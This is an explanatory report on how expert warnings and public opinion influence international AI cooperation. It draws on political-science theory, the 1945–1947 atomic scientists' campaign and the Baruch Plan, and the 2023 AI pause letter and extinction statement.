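# How expert warnings and public opinion affect international AI cooperation

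## How opinion can reach foreign policy

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) covers whatever governments do together about the technology's risks and benefits, from a leader's remark after a meeting to a treaty. Governments have held a series of AI summits since November 2023, when Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, which released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). It also runs a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which began that month with a two-day meeting in Geneva for governments, technology companies, academics and civil society, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The United States and China also hold direct talks. The Council of Europe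 opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024, and scientists and campaigners have proposed others. These proposals mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields.

Scientists, heads of AI companies, religious leaders and large majorities in polls have asked governments to go further than this. The effect of these requests is hard to establish, since a government that signs an agreement after a warning might have signed it anyway. It also depends a good deal on who is asking.

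### Whose opinion, and how much it weighs

Elite opinion means the views of people with direct access to policymaking, such as officials, legislators, leading scientists, company heads and senior commentators. Mass opinion means the views of the general public, usually as measured by surveys.

*Elites in the Making and Breaking of Foreign Policy* (Saunders, 2022) distinguishes foreign policy elites, who have relevant expertise or control foreign policy resources, from general elites, such as business leaders, who hold high positions elsewhere. Most AI scientists and company heads start out as general elites, but some later become government advisers or join delegations. Saunders cautioned that the same person may behave quite differently in a new role, so a scientist's public warnings are an uncertain guide to what that scientist will push for inside a ministry.

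Counting opinions also leaves out how much people care. Salience is the weight that people give an issue against others, as distinct from which side they take. A commuter may want both cheaper train fares and a new park bench, and change their vote only over the fares. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, set this out as a formula. In its simplest form, a voter's support for a politician is

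support = a + B × (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … ),

where a is a starting level, each d is the distance between the voter's position and the politician's on one issue, and each w is the weight that the voter puts on that issue. The weights add up to 1, and B is negative, because distance costs support.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is −1, distance runs from 0 to 10, and a voter gives the cost of living a weight of 0.5 and AI treaties a weight of 0.02. A politician as far as possible from this voter on AI treaties loses 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units of support, while a politician one step away on the cost of living loses 0.5. So even if nine in ten voters favoured an AI treaty, a politician who flatly opposed it could still do better than one who differed slightly from voters on the cost of living.

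Pollsters often measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien objected that the answers reflect both how much people care about an issue and how badly it is going. Someone may care a great deal about clean water but never name it because their water is already clean. In American data from 1973 to 2000, he found that mentions of the economy rose when economic indicators weakened, and mentions of foreign affairs rose when dislike of Russia grew. So if few people name AI in such a poll, that is only weak evidence that they do not care about it.

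On an unfamiliar issue, many people adopt the view of someone they trust. An elite cue is a signal of such a view from a trusted leader or party. For example, a resident who has not read a local spending proposal might vote for it because the mayor they support is in favour.

A policy entrepreneur is someone who puts time and reputation into getting a proposal onto a government's agenda. Success depends heavily on luck and timing. The political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as separate streams of problems, proposals and politics. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain his framework, there is sometimes a brief chance to join the streams, which Kingdon called a policy window. A small-scale example is a parent who spends two years of evenings asking the town council for a pedestrian crossing, and who may get it in the week after an accident if the drawings are ready.

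The last term, epistemic community, means a network of recognised experts who share a diagnosis and advise several governments at once, though people often use it loosely for any group of experts. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), which opens a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, lists what members of such a community have in common: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical programme directed at policy. For example, doctors in many countries might agree that smoking causes lung cancer, agree on what sort of study shows it, want to prevent those deaths, and press their health ministries for a tobacco tax.

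Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires members to share causal beliefs, not just methods. AI researchers as a whole do not meet it, because they disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control, the causal belief on which most of the warnings rest. Those who agree on this may form one. Haas did not restrict the idea to natural scientists, though Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticized most later research for focusing narrowly on groups of scientists.

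### The routes

The shortest route runs directly from experts to officials. In Haas's account, a crisis, a failed policy or a new technical development leaves officials unsure what is going on, so they turn to specialists. The specialists explain the causes and likely consequences, which helps officials work out their own country's interest, something they may not have known before. For example, a minister who learns that certain gases destroy the ozone layer has a reason to limit them. Some specialists take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their ideas can outlast the original alarm. Officials in one state then influence officials in others, and policies converge.

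In the well-known case of nuclear arms control, Adler (1992) argued in *The emergence of cooperation* that an American community of experts played a key role in developing the idea internationally. He described that community as a collection of factions that found common ground against shared rivals, so experts may not need to agree on everything.

Haas himself expected experts to have the most effect where officials are regulating something for the first time and hold no strong views about it. He also accepted that the distribution of power among states strongly affects how far governments follow expert advice. One study in the same journal issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on issues that were not politically contested. AI policy may have been such an issue a few years ago, but it is hard to call it one now that two presidents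 have negotiated over it.

Experts can also bypass officials and persuade the public to press them. This works only if experts can change public opinion and public opinion can influence officials. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) tested the first step with nine survey experiments on subjects including climate change, the rise of China and the use of force. Participants read a basic description of each issue, and the experiments varied whether a widely held expert view came from an expert with no party label, a Republican expert or a Democratic one. Where many people did not yet share the experts' view and the parties were not far apart, all three kinds of expert moved opinion, even among people from the opposing party. Where the issue already divided the parties, people resisted the unlabelled experts, and messages with a party label only drove the two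 sides further apart. If AI follows the same pattern, an open letter from scientists will persuade the most people before the parties have taken sides.

Experiments also suggest that public opinion influences officials. *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) describes an experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament read about a crisis and received randomly varied information about public opinion. They were more willing to use force when told that the public favoured it, and they believed that defying the public would hurt them politically. In a companion experiment, citizens in Israel and the United States judged parties or candidates with many randomly varied characteristics, and security policy affected their judgments about as much as economic or religious policy. So voters can affect policy both by making current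 politicians fear a backlash and by electing different ones. But both experiments concern security, which voters evidently care about a great deal. An AI treaty may matter much less in an election, as research on why opinion fails to move policy suggests.

Party and government leaders also influence public opinion. Saunders pointed out that most people, being busy, rationally pay little attention to foreign policy and may in effect leave it to elites. Guisinger and Saunders drew on an older model by the political scientist John Zaller, in which well-informed people become more supportive of government policy when leaders agree, and people side with the leaders who share their political leanings when leaders are divided. A president who wants an AI agreement can use public statements to build support for it, and an opposition leader can use them to erode it. This makes polls harder to interpret.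 If a survey finds strong support for AI talks a month after the president endorsed them, the endorsement may have produced that support.

Public opinion in one country can also change what other countries expect it to do. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, 2025) reports an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees in policy roles. The experiment varied how much the public backed nuclear strikes in realistic scenarios. Sympathetic public opinion strongly affected how credible the participants found other states' nuclear threats. Promises might work in a similar way. If Chinese officials believe that American voters want limits on AI, they may think an American pledge is more likely to survive the next election. This is an extrapolation, and a promise to hold back differs from a threat to strike in ways that could matter. The effect would also depend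 on officials believing foreign polls.

### What governments can do in response

Government responses fall on four levels, ordered by how formally each one ties a government down.

1. Words. A leader states a view or reports an understanding, and nothing further has to follow. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
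2. Standing bodies. Governments create a forum or channel that is meant to go on working after the meeting ends. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists two from the Washington summit of September 2026: a China–US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents.
3. Non-binding commitments. Governments promise particular conduct in writing but accept no legal duty. In the declaration from the Bletchley summit, 28 countries and the European Union resolved to work together on the risks of frontier AI.
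4. Binding rules. Governments accept obligations in law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has a Framework Convention on AI, the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. It had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

The two governments used different names for the body they created in September. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the US government now also uses "SI" to mean AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the summit, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

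A higher-level response does not always matter more. The Framework Convention needs ratification as well as signatures. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 but is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The treaty also does not cover national defence. A telephone line between Washington and Beijing that officials answer during an AI accident could matter more than such a treaty, although it ranks two levels lower.

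### Telling influence from coincidence

Suppose several hundred scientists publish an open letter about AI and biological weapons in March, and in June their government opens an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Newspapers and the signers credit the letter. People often infer in such cases that the letter led to the institute, but they may be wrong.

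Process tracing can test whether an expert warning caused a decision, by examining the order of events and what the deciders said and knew at each step. Haas called the techniques for showing expert influence "straightforward but painstaking". For example, if a government had already budgeted for an AI institute the autumn before scientists published a letter calling for one, the letter cannot be the reason the institute exists. A minister quoting the letter at the institute's opening is weak evidence of its influence, because politicians like to have scientists' support for decisions they have already made. A memo from before the decision is better evidence, and if it mentions only the wish to keep up with an ally, the letter is even less likely to have caused the decision.

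Haas wanted studies to compare countries where an expert community was active with similar countries where it was not. If one government opened an AI institute after its scientists published a warning letter, and a neighbouring government with no such letter opened the same kind of institute that summer, something other than the letter probably influenced both governments. For example, an alarming new model may have frightened the scientists into writing and the ministers into spending, in which case the letter would not explain the institute.

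It also matters whether the effect lasted. Haas asked for evidence from before, during and after the period when experts were active, because their influence can fade once they leave. An institute that a new minister closes two years later is a smaller effect than one that survives a change of government.

The letter may still have had an effect. Suppose the autumn budget described an institute to test AI systems for bias, but the institute that opened in June also had a biosecurity team. Suppose too that the neighbour's institute had no such team, and that the minutes of a meeting in May quote the letter. Then the scientists probably changed what the institute does, even though they did not create it. Their letter may also have led officials to quietly drop an option, such as leaving the testing to the companies, which would leave few traces. Anyone who asks only whether the letter "worked"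 is likely to miss both effects.

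## The atomic scientists and international control, 1945–1947

Physicists and chemists on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the American atomic bomb, began asking for international rules on the weapon before it was first tested. After Hiroshima they made the same request to Congress and the public. In June 1946 the United States presented a plan for international control to the United Nations (UN), but by the end of that year the plan had almost no chance of being adopted. Historians have studied the papers of most of the Americans involved and some of the Soviets, so we can be fairly confident about which steps the scientists influenced.

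### A secret warning

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the earliest attempt to bring the bomb under international control in 1944, when he privately urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about it and start negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period written with AI in mind, recount that Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, while Roosevelt mainly came away thinking Bohr might be a security risk.

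The next warning came from the project's laboratory in Chicago. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). When the news reached Chicago, a group of scientists led by the physicist James Franck formed a committee. Its members included Leo Szilard, who had lobbied the government in 1939 to start a bomb programme, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the committee's report.

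Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, and a country as large as the Soviet Union would almost certainly have uranium. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. Having more bombs would not make the United States safe either, because a rival that feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. The remaining options were an international agreement or dispersing American industry and the population of the big cities.

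The Franck Report argued that if the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would have little reason to trust it when it later proposed to abolish such weapons. The report recommended first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. It added that even someone with no hope of an agreement on international control should want to delay using the bomb, since the first use would start the arms race.

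The scientists' technical forecast was good. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, whereas General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said it would take the Soviets twenty. The scientists' forecast of public opinion was much worse. They cited polls in which Americans opposed using poison gas even to shorten the war, and felt certain that people who understood nuclear weapons would support every attempt to prevent their use. But Gallup found that 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan and 10% disapproved in a poll taken between 10 and 15 August 1945 (Gallup, 2005).

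The Interim Committee had made its recommendation before Franck's group began writing its report, and did not change it. The report was also secret, so its signers could not appeal to anyone outside the government.

### The campaign after Hiroshima

After the bomb became public knowledge, scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York formed local associations. By the end of 1945 these had joined together in what became the Federation of American Scientists. Rabinowitch helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago. In 1946 Albert Einstein became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a small group of famous scientists who raised money for the scientists' campaign.

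Much of the atomic scientists' work was ordinary lobbying. Between October and December 1945, about thirty of them went to Washington, where they met officials and members of Congress, gave interviews and spoke on the radio. The historian Jessica Wang, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, writes that they "built influence in excess of their numbers". Others toured the country. According to the magazine Swing (1946), by November they were telling audiences that trying to keep the bomb secret was futile and that no known defence worked against it.

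*One World or None*, a book of short essays by Einstein, Bohr, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others, was published in March 1946. In one chapter the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a single bomb would do to Manhattan. A short film with the same title followed. The scientists were trying to reach newspaper readers and legislators, and did not build a mass membership like that of the nuclear freeze movement in the 1980s.

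The scientists' first target was the domestic May–Johnson bill, which Congress took up in October 1945. The army backed the bill, which would have given the military a large part in running atomic energy. Most rank-and-file scientists opposed it, but Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, supported it, as did the government's senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December. In August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the programme under a civilian commission.

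This was the campaign's clearest success. Scientists in Washington were well placed to win it because Congress could settle the matter alone, without Soviet agreement. But it did little for international control and in some ways set it back. Under the Act, officials could not share even industrial know-how with another country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, found that American scientists devoted far more energy in 1946 to civilian control at home than to analysing their government's plans for international control. Because the two debates ran at the same time, Republicans who sided with the military on the domestic bill also came to side with it on the international question.

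### The plan for an international authority

Governments responded quickly at first. In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian leaders called for a UN commission on atomic energy. Stalin agreed to one in December, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946. On this report's scale of responses, governments had moved from words to a standing body within six months of Hiroshima.

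The scientists were only part of the reason the United States pursued international control. Zaidi and Dafoe, following the historian Gregg Herken, find that domestic pressure pushed Truman to endorse it before his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. But Byrnes came to support the idea after he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. In January 1946 he set up a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a policy, partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department and away from Congress.

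Acheson's committee gave the work to a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The board wrote in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that it started from a commitment to international control that the government had already made. Its members had to work out the method, and Oppenheimer had a large influence on it. He taught the others the physics, took the lead in drafting, and brought in many of the movement's ideas. The board's text, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

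The board's main problem was that the same uranium mines and processing plants serve both power stations and bombs. If governments owned them, inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with the product. The board therefore proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant itself. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the agreement, whatever their purpose. Countries could still run power stations and do research under licence, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" by mixing it with another isotope so that it would not readily explode.

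The Authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no country would be far ahead of the rest. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages but would not stop work before the Authority existed. The consultants did not settle what would happen to the bombs the United States already had. Zaidi and Dafoe think the vagueness was probably deliberate, since some Americans wanted to destroy the bombs and others wanted the UN to keep them.

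Denaturing was the plan's weak point, and it has never worked as the consultants hoped. In 1945, Franck and colleagues had guessed that a government would need two or three years to develop a way to reverse it. The consultants admitted that it was not foolproof. After public criticism, Groves convened Manhattan Project scientists to review how much safety it offered, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

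In March 1946 Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position at the UN, largely because Congress and conservatives liked him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and changed it. He left mining and refining largely to private industry, with the Authority owning only the most dangerous activities, and he wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the earlier report had not addressed enforcement or the veto, and Baruch added penalties for violators and ended the great powers' right to veto them. The United States would give up its own bombs only at the end, once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

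Baruch defended the penalties by appealing to public opinion. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable to the Australian government, quotes him as saying that the peoples of the world wanted "an international law with teeth in it".

In his speech of 14 June, Baruch had proposed inspection first and disarmament last. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own law, and the veto would stay. The Soviet proposal left inspection vaguely for later, so each side's plan put the early risk on the other.

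The two delegations argued mostly about the veto, which several Americans thought was beside the point. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, observed that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, even by declaring war, whether or not anyone had a veto. He thought the survey was a much bigger obstacle. In his view, the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantage was that the Americans did not know about its scientific progress or its uranium, and Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to go ahead.

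Expert advice had some effect in Moscow too. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes an October 1946 letter to Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov from Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation. Skobel'tsyn warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Holloway doubts the timing was a coincidence. He also thinks Stalin wanted a coherent alternative to the Baruch Plan for political reasons, whether or not any agreement was possible.

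On 30 December 1946 the UN commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the result was a defeat for the plan. It formally ended on 22 June 1948, when the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against a resolution that the nine other Council members supported (Office of the Historian 1948).

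### What Americans told the pollsters

Americans had well-developed views on the bomb but less developed ones on what to do about it. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946) collected results from Gallup and the National Opinion Research Center (NORC). The last row of the table comes from *Time*'s report of later Gallup figures.

| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 1945 | UN Security Council controls the secret of making atomic bombs, or the US keeps it | 14% UN, 73% US |
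| Gallup, October 1945 | The same | 17% UN, 71% US |
| Gallup, October 1945 | The US can keep the secret, or other nations will develop bombs | 22% can keep it, 65% others will develop them |
| NORC, November 1945 | For defence, rely more on making better bombs than anyone else, or on a world organisation that stops every country from using them | 43% better bombs, 48% world organisation |
| NORC, December 1945 | Best chance of preventing use: a UN law against any country making bombs, with worldwide detectives, or a world police force with bombs of its own | 54% UN law, 31% police force |
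| Gallup, May 1946 and later | The US should go on making atomic bombs | 61%, later 70% |

A campaigner could accurately have quoted the fourth row and an opponent the second, because the questions ask about different things. The word "secret" suggests a possession that the country might give away, while the November NORC question described a world organisation that would bind everyone, including the United States. The December question does not measure support, because it asked people to suppose that the organisation would try. In another October 1945 poll, about two-thirds of Americans wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs as weapons.

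The best evidence of what people meant comes from interviews in the summer of 1946, before and after the navy's atomic tests at Bikini. Eberhart (1947) summarised them for the *Bulletin*, and *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (Cottrell and Eberhart, 1948) also drew on them. About 98% of people had heard of the bomb, but a third could not say even roughly what the United Nations was for. Those who could overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb. Most of them took the proposal to mean handing the secret to foreign countries.

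Many of these opponents had just told the interviewer that other countries would soon have the bomb anyway. The scientists had worked hardest to get this fact across, and people had learned it without changing their view of what the government should do.

Survey respondents were less frightened than *One World or None* might have made them. Half said they were not worried at all about the bomb, and only a quarter said they were worried. Few of the unworried thought it was harmless. They tended to say they could do nothing about it, or that it was a matter for the government. Eberhart found that there was broad support for international cooperation in general, but that people became suspicious when a specific concession came up, especially one involving Russia.

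Public concern about the bomb also had low salience. When Gallup asked in October 1945 about the most important problem for the coming year, 42% said jobs and 2% said controlling the atomic bomb. Such answers measure concern imperfectly, but they gave politicians little reason to expect people to base their votes on the issue.

### Why the plan failed

The simplest explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. In August 1945, months before the United States proposed one, he ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he firmly opposed allowing foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. A retired diplomat's recollection is weak evidence on its own, but it fits what Stalin did at the time. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating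 if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

The American terms made it easy for the Soviet Union to refuse. Baruch and his colleagues thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected their country to stay ahead for decades. Historians disagree about how sincere the Americans were. Shane Maddock has presented the plan as a propaganda exercise, while Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. American sincerity may not have mattered much, because the original Acheson–Lilienthal scheme would also have put foreign managers in charge of Soviet mines, and Stalin would probably not have accepted that from anyone.

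Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. In their account, the underlying difficulty was that Soviet leaders would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to their state's survival. They doubt that better American policymaking would have saved the plan.

In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), Paul Boyer argued that the scientists' use of fear in their campaign backfired, because frightened people wanted American superiority more than a world authority. Gallup's later figures seem to support him. Between September 1945 and a later poll, the share of Americans who thought that developing the bomb had been a good idea fell from 69% to 55%, while the share who wanted to keep making bombs rose.

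But the timing doesn't fit Boyer's argument well. In September 1945, before the scientists had begun campaigning in earnest, 73% already wanted to keep the secret, and Eberhart's interviews suggest that most people were not very frightened a year later. Fear of the Soviet Union is a better explanation than fear of the bomb. William Lydgate, the editor of the Gallup Poll, wrote in an article reproduced by Old Magazine Articles that within a year of Japan's defeat almost nobody expected Russia to cooperate. Lawrence Wittner's *One World or None* (1993), a history of the disarmament movement in many countries, also puts more weight on the Cold War and on official hostility.

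The scientists also lost access to decision-makers. Oppenheimer annoyed Truman, who called him a "cry-baby scientist" after a meeting in October 1945. In February 1946 the press revealed that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets, and Groves may have been the source. The story made scientists with foreign friends look like security risks, and some at Oak Ridge grew quieter after rumours that a congressional committee would investigate them. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on *A Peril and a Hope*, Alice Kimball Smith's 1965 history of the movement, write that the spy story and Baruch's subsequent appointment caught the scientists unprepared, and that they never found an effective reply to either.

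This loss of access probably explains why Baruch's terms were harsher than Oppenheimer's, but it cannot explain the Soviet refusal, since American scientists never had access to Stalin.

Public opinion influenced American negotiators, but not in the way the scientists had hoped. Baruch worried about even small changes in support for his proposals. Because he had told the public that the veto issue was vital, he had little room to compromise on it. Some of the plan's more hard-headed supporters thought that holding talks would satisfy the public, and that the Soviet Union would be blamed if the talks failed. Americans wanted their government to seek an agreement and to keep the bomb, and in 1946 it could do both.

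### How far the comparison with AI holds

People now draw lessons for AI from this episode. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The campaign group ControlAI concludes in *Cold War to Code War* that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when they would gain from it, and that an AI agreement should make this easier. Both may be right, but it is risky to draw lessons about design from a negotiation that would probably have failed under any design. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case whose outcome one shock could have changed, and recommend studying how people formed their beliefs and strategies during it.

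Atomic energy and AI differ in ways that mostly make AI harder to control. In 1946 governments owned everything important to atomic energy, so the United States could offer to hand over its plants. Private companies build most advanced AI, so a government would have to impose terms on them before it could make a similar offer. Atomic energy had almost no commercial value yet, whereas AI is already used in much of the economy. Uranium has to be mined, and bomb tests are hard to hide. Zaidi and Dafoe think that nuclear supply chains and tests are easier to monitor than AI. They add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, while there is no obvious point at which a greater lead in AI stops being useful.

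The danger was also much plainer in 1945 than it is with AI today, because atomic bombs had just destroyed two cities. Even so, most Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and wanted to keep the weapon. This casts doubt on the assumption of some AI campaigners that a visible disaster would win over the public. An AI accident in the United States could well affect American opinion differently, because the people of Hiroshima were enemy civilians.

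Atomic scientists quarrelled over the May–Johnson bill but broadly agreed that other countries would soon have the bomb, whereas AI researchers disagree about the danger itself. But the atomic scientists had worked under secrecy rules during the war, and Groves could win an argument by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the files. Much more AI research is public, so it is harder to dismiss critics this way.

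In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe counted relations between the great powers as another difference, because the powers of the 1940s had incompatible economic systems and their rivalry was closer to a contest that only one side could win. Of the differences they described, this one has held up worst.

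## The 2023 pause letter and extinction statement, and what governments did

In spring 2023, two non-profit groups published appeals about the dangers of advanced AI, signed by scientists and company heads. In March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction. By the end of the year, Britain had held an international summit, the G7 group of wealthy democracies had agreed on a code of conduct for AI companies, and the United States had ordered developers to report on their largest models. Governments had begun some of this work before the appeals came out, so the appeals' influence should be judged by what changed afterwards.

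### The pause letter

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the important developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

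The signers also asked for measures that would outlast the pause. They wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and make developers liable for harm. They also called for watermarks on synthetic media, an auditing and certification system, and public money for safety research.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers on 29 March, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was building AI models. The Future of Life Institute now counts 31,810. According to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), institute staff wrote the text after consulting the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Someone leaked the letter early, and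 people maliciously added false names before the institute could check them.

### The extinction statement

Those who signed the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center explained that experts found it difficult to voice their most severe concerns, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared them.

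Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, signed the statement along with Bengio. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the release that people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed.

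The pause letter asked particular laboratories to stop work, whereas the head of a laboratory could sign the extinction statement and continue training models. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, put the number of signers at more than 350 and suggested that a single sentence was perhaps the only text they could all have agreed on.

Haas expected an epistemic community to share a practical programme. The pause letter included one, but many experts rejected it. The extinction statement had wider support among the leading laboratories but included no programme, so a minister could agree with it fully and respond by either creating a regulator or holding a conference.

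### Objections and replies

The pause letter cited a well-known paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. All four criticised the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was a privilege "that some of us don't have". Reuters also reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life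 Institute.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gave examples of such harms in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to write 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. Workers who filtered toxic material out of ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour, and a pause on new models would not address either problem.

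Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a related case against the extinction statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that a malicious person with AI's help is likely to do any harm a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They suspected that most signers thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could predict. If so, they argued, more urgent risks should come first.

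Two volunteers who had helped collect the signatures replied in August. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that present and future harms both arise because developers cannot make AI systems reliably behave as intended and competition pushes companies to release them too soon. One of their examples was a health system that allocated care by predicted cost and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. They argued that independent audits would help with both that problem and loss of control. A group of policy researchers that included Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, took a similar position, and VentureBeat quoted its view that both kinds of risk "warrant urgent attention".

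Events have partly supported each side. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as the most powerful models, so attention to extreme risk did not crowd out other issues in Washington. Britain's summit was narrower, and critics complained at the time about its focus on hypothetical dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that the important security risks required no leap in AI capabilities. But a leap in capabilities did create such a risk in 2026, when the British government's testing institute warned that Anthropic's Mythos model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

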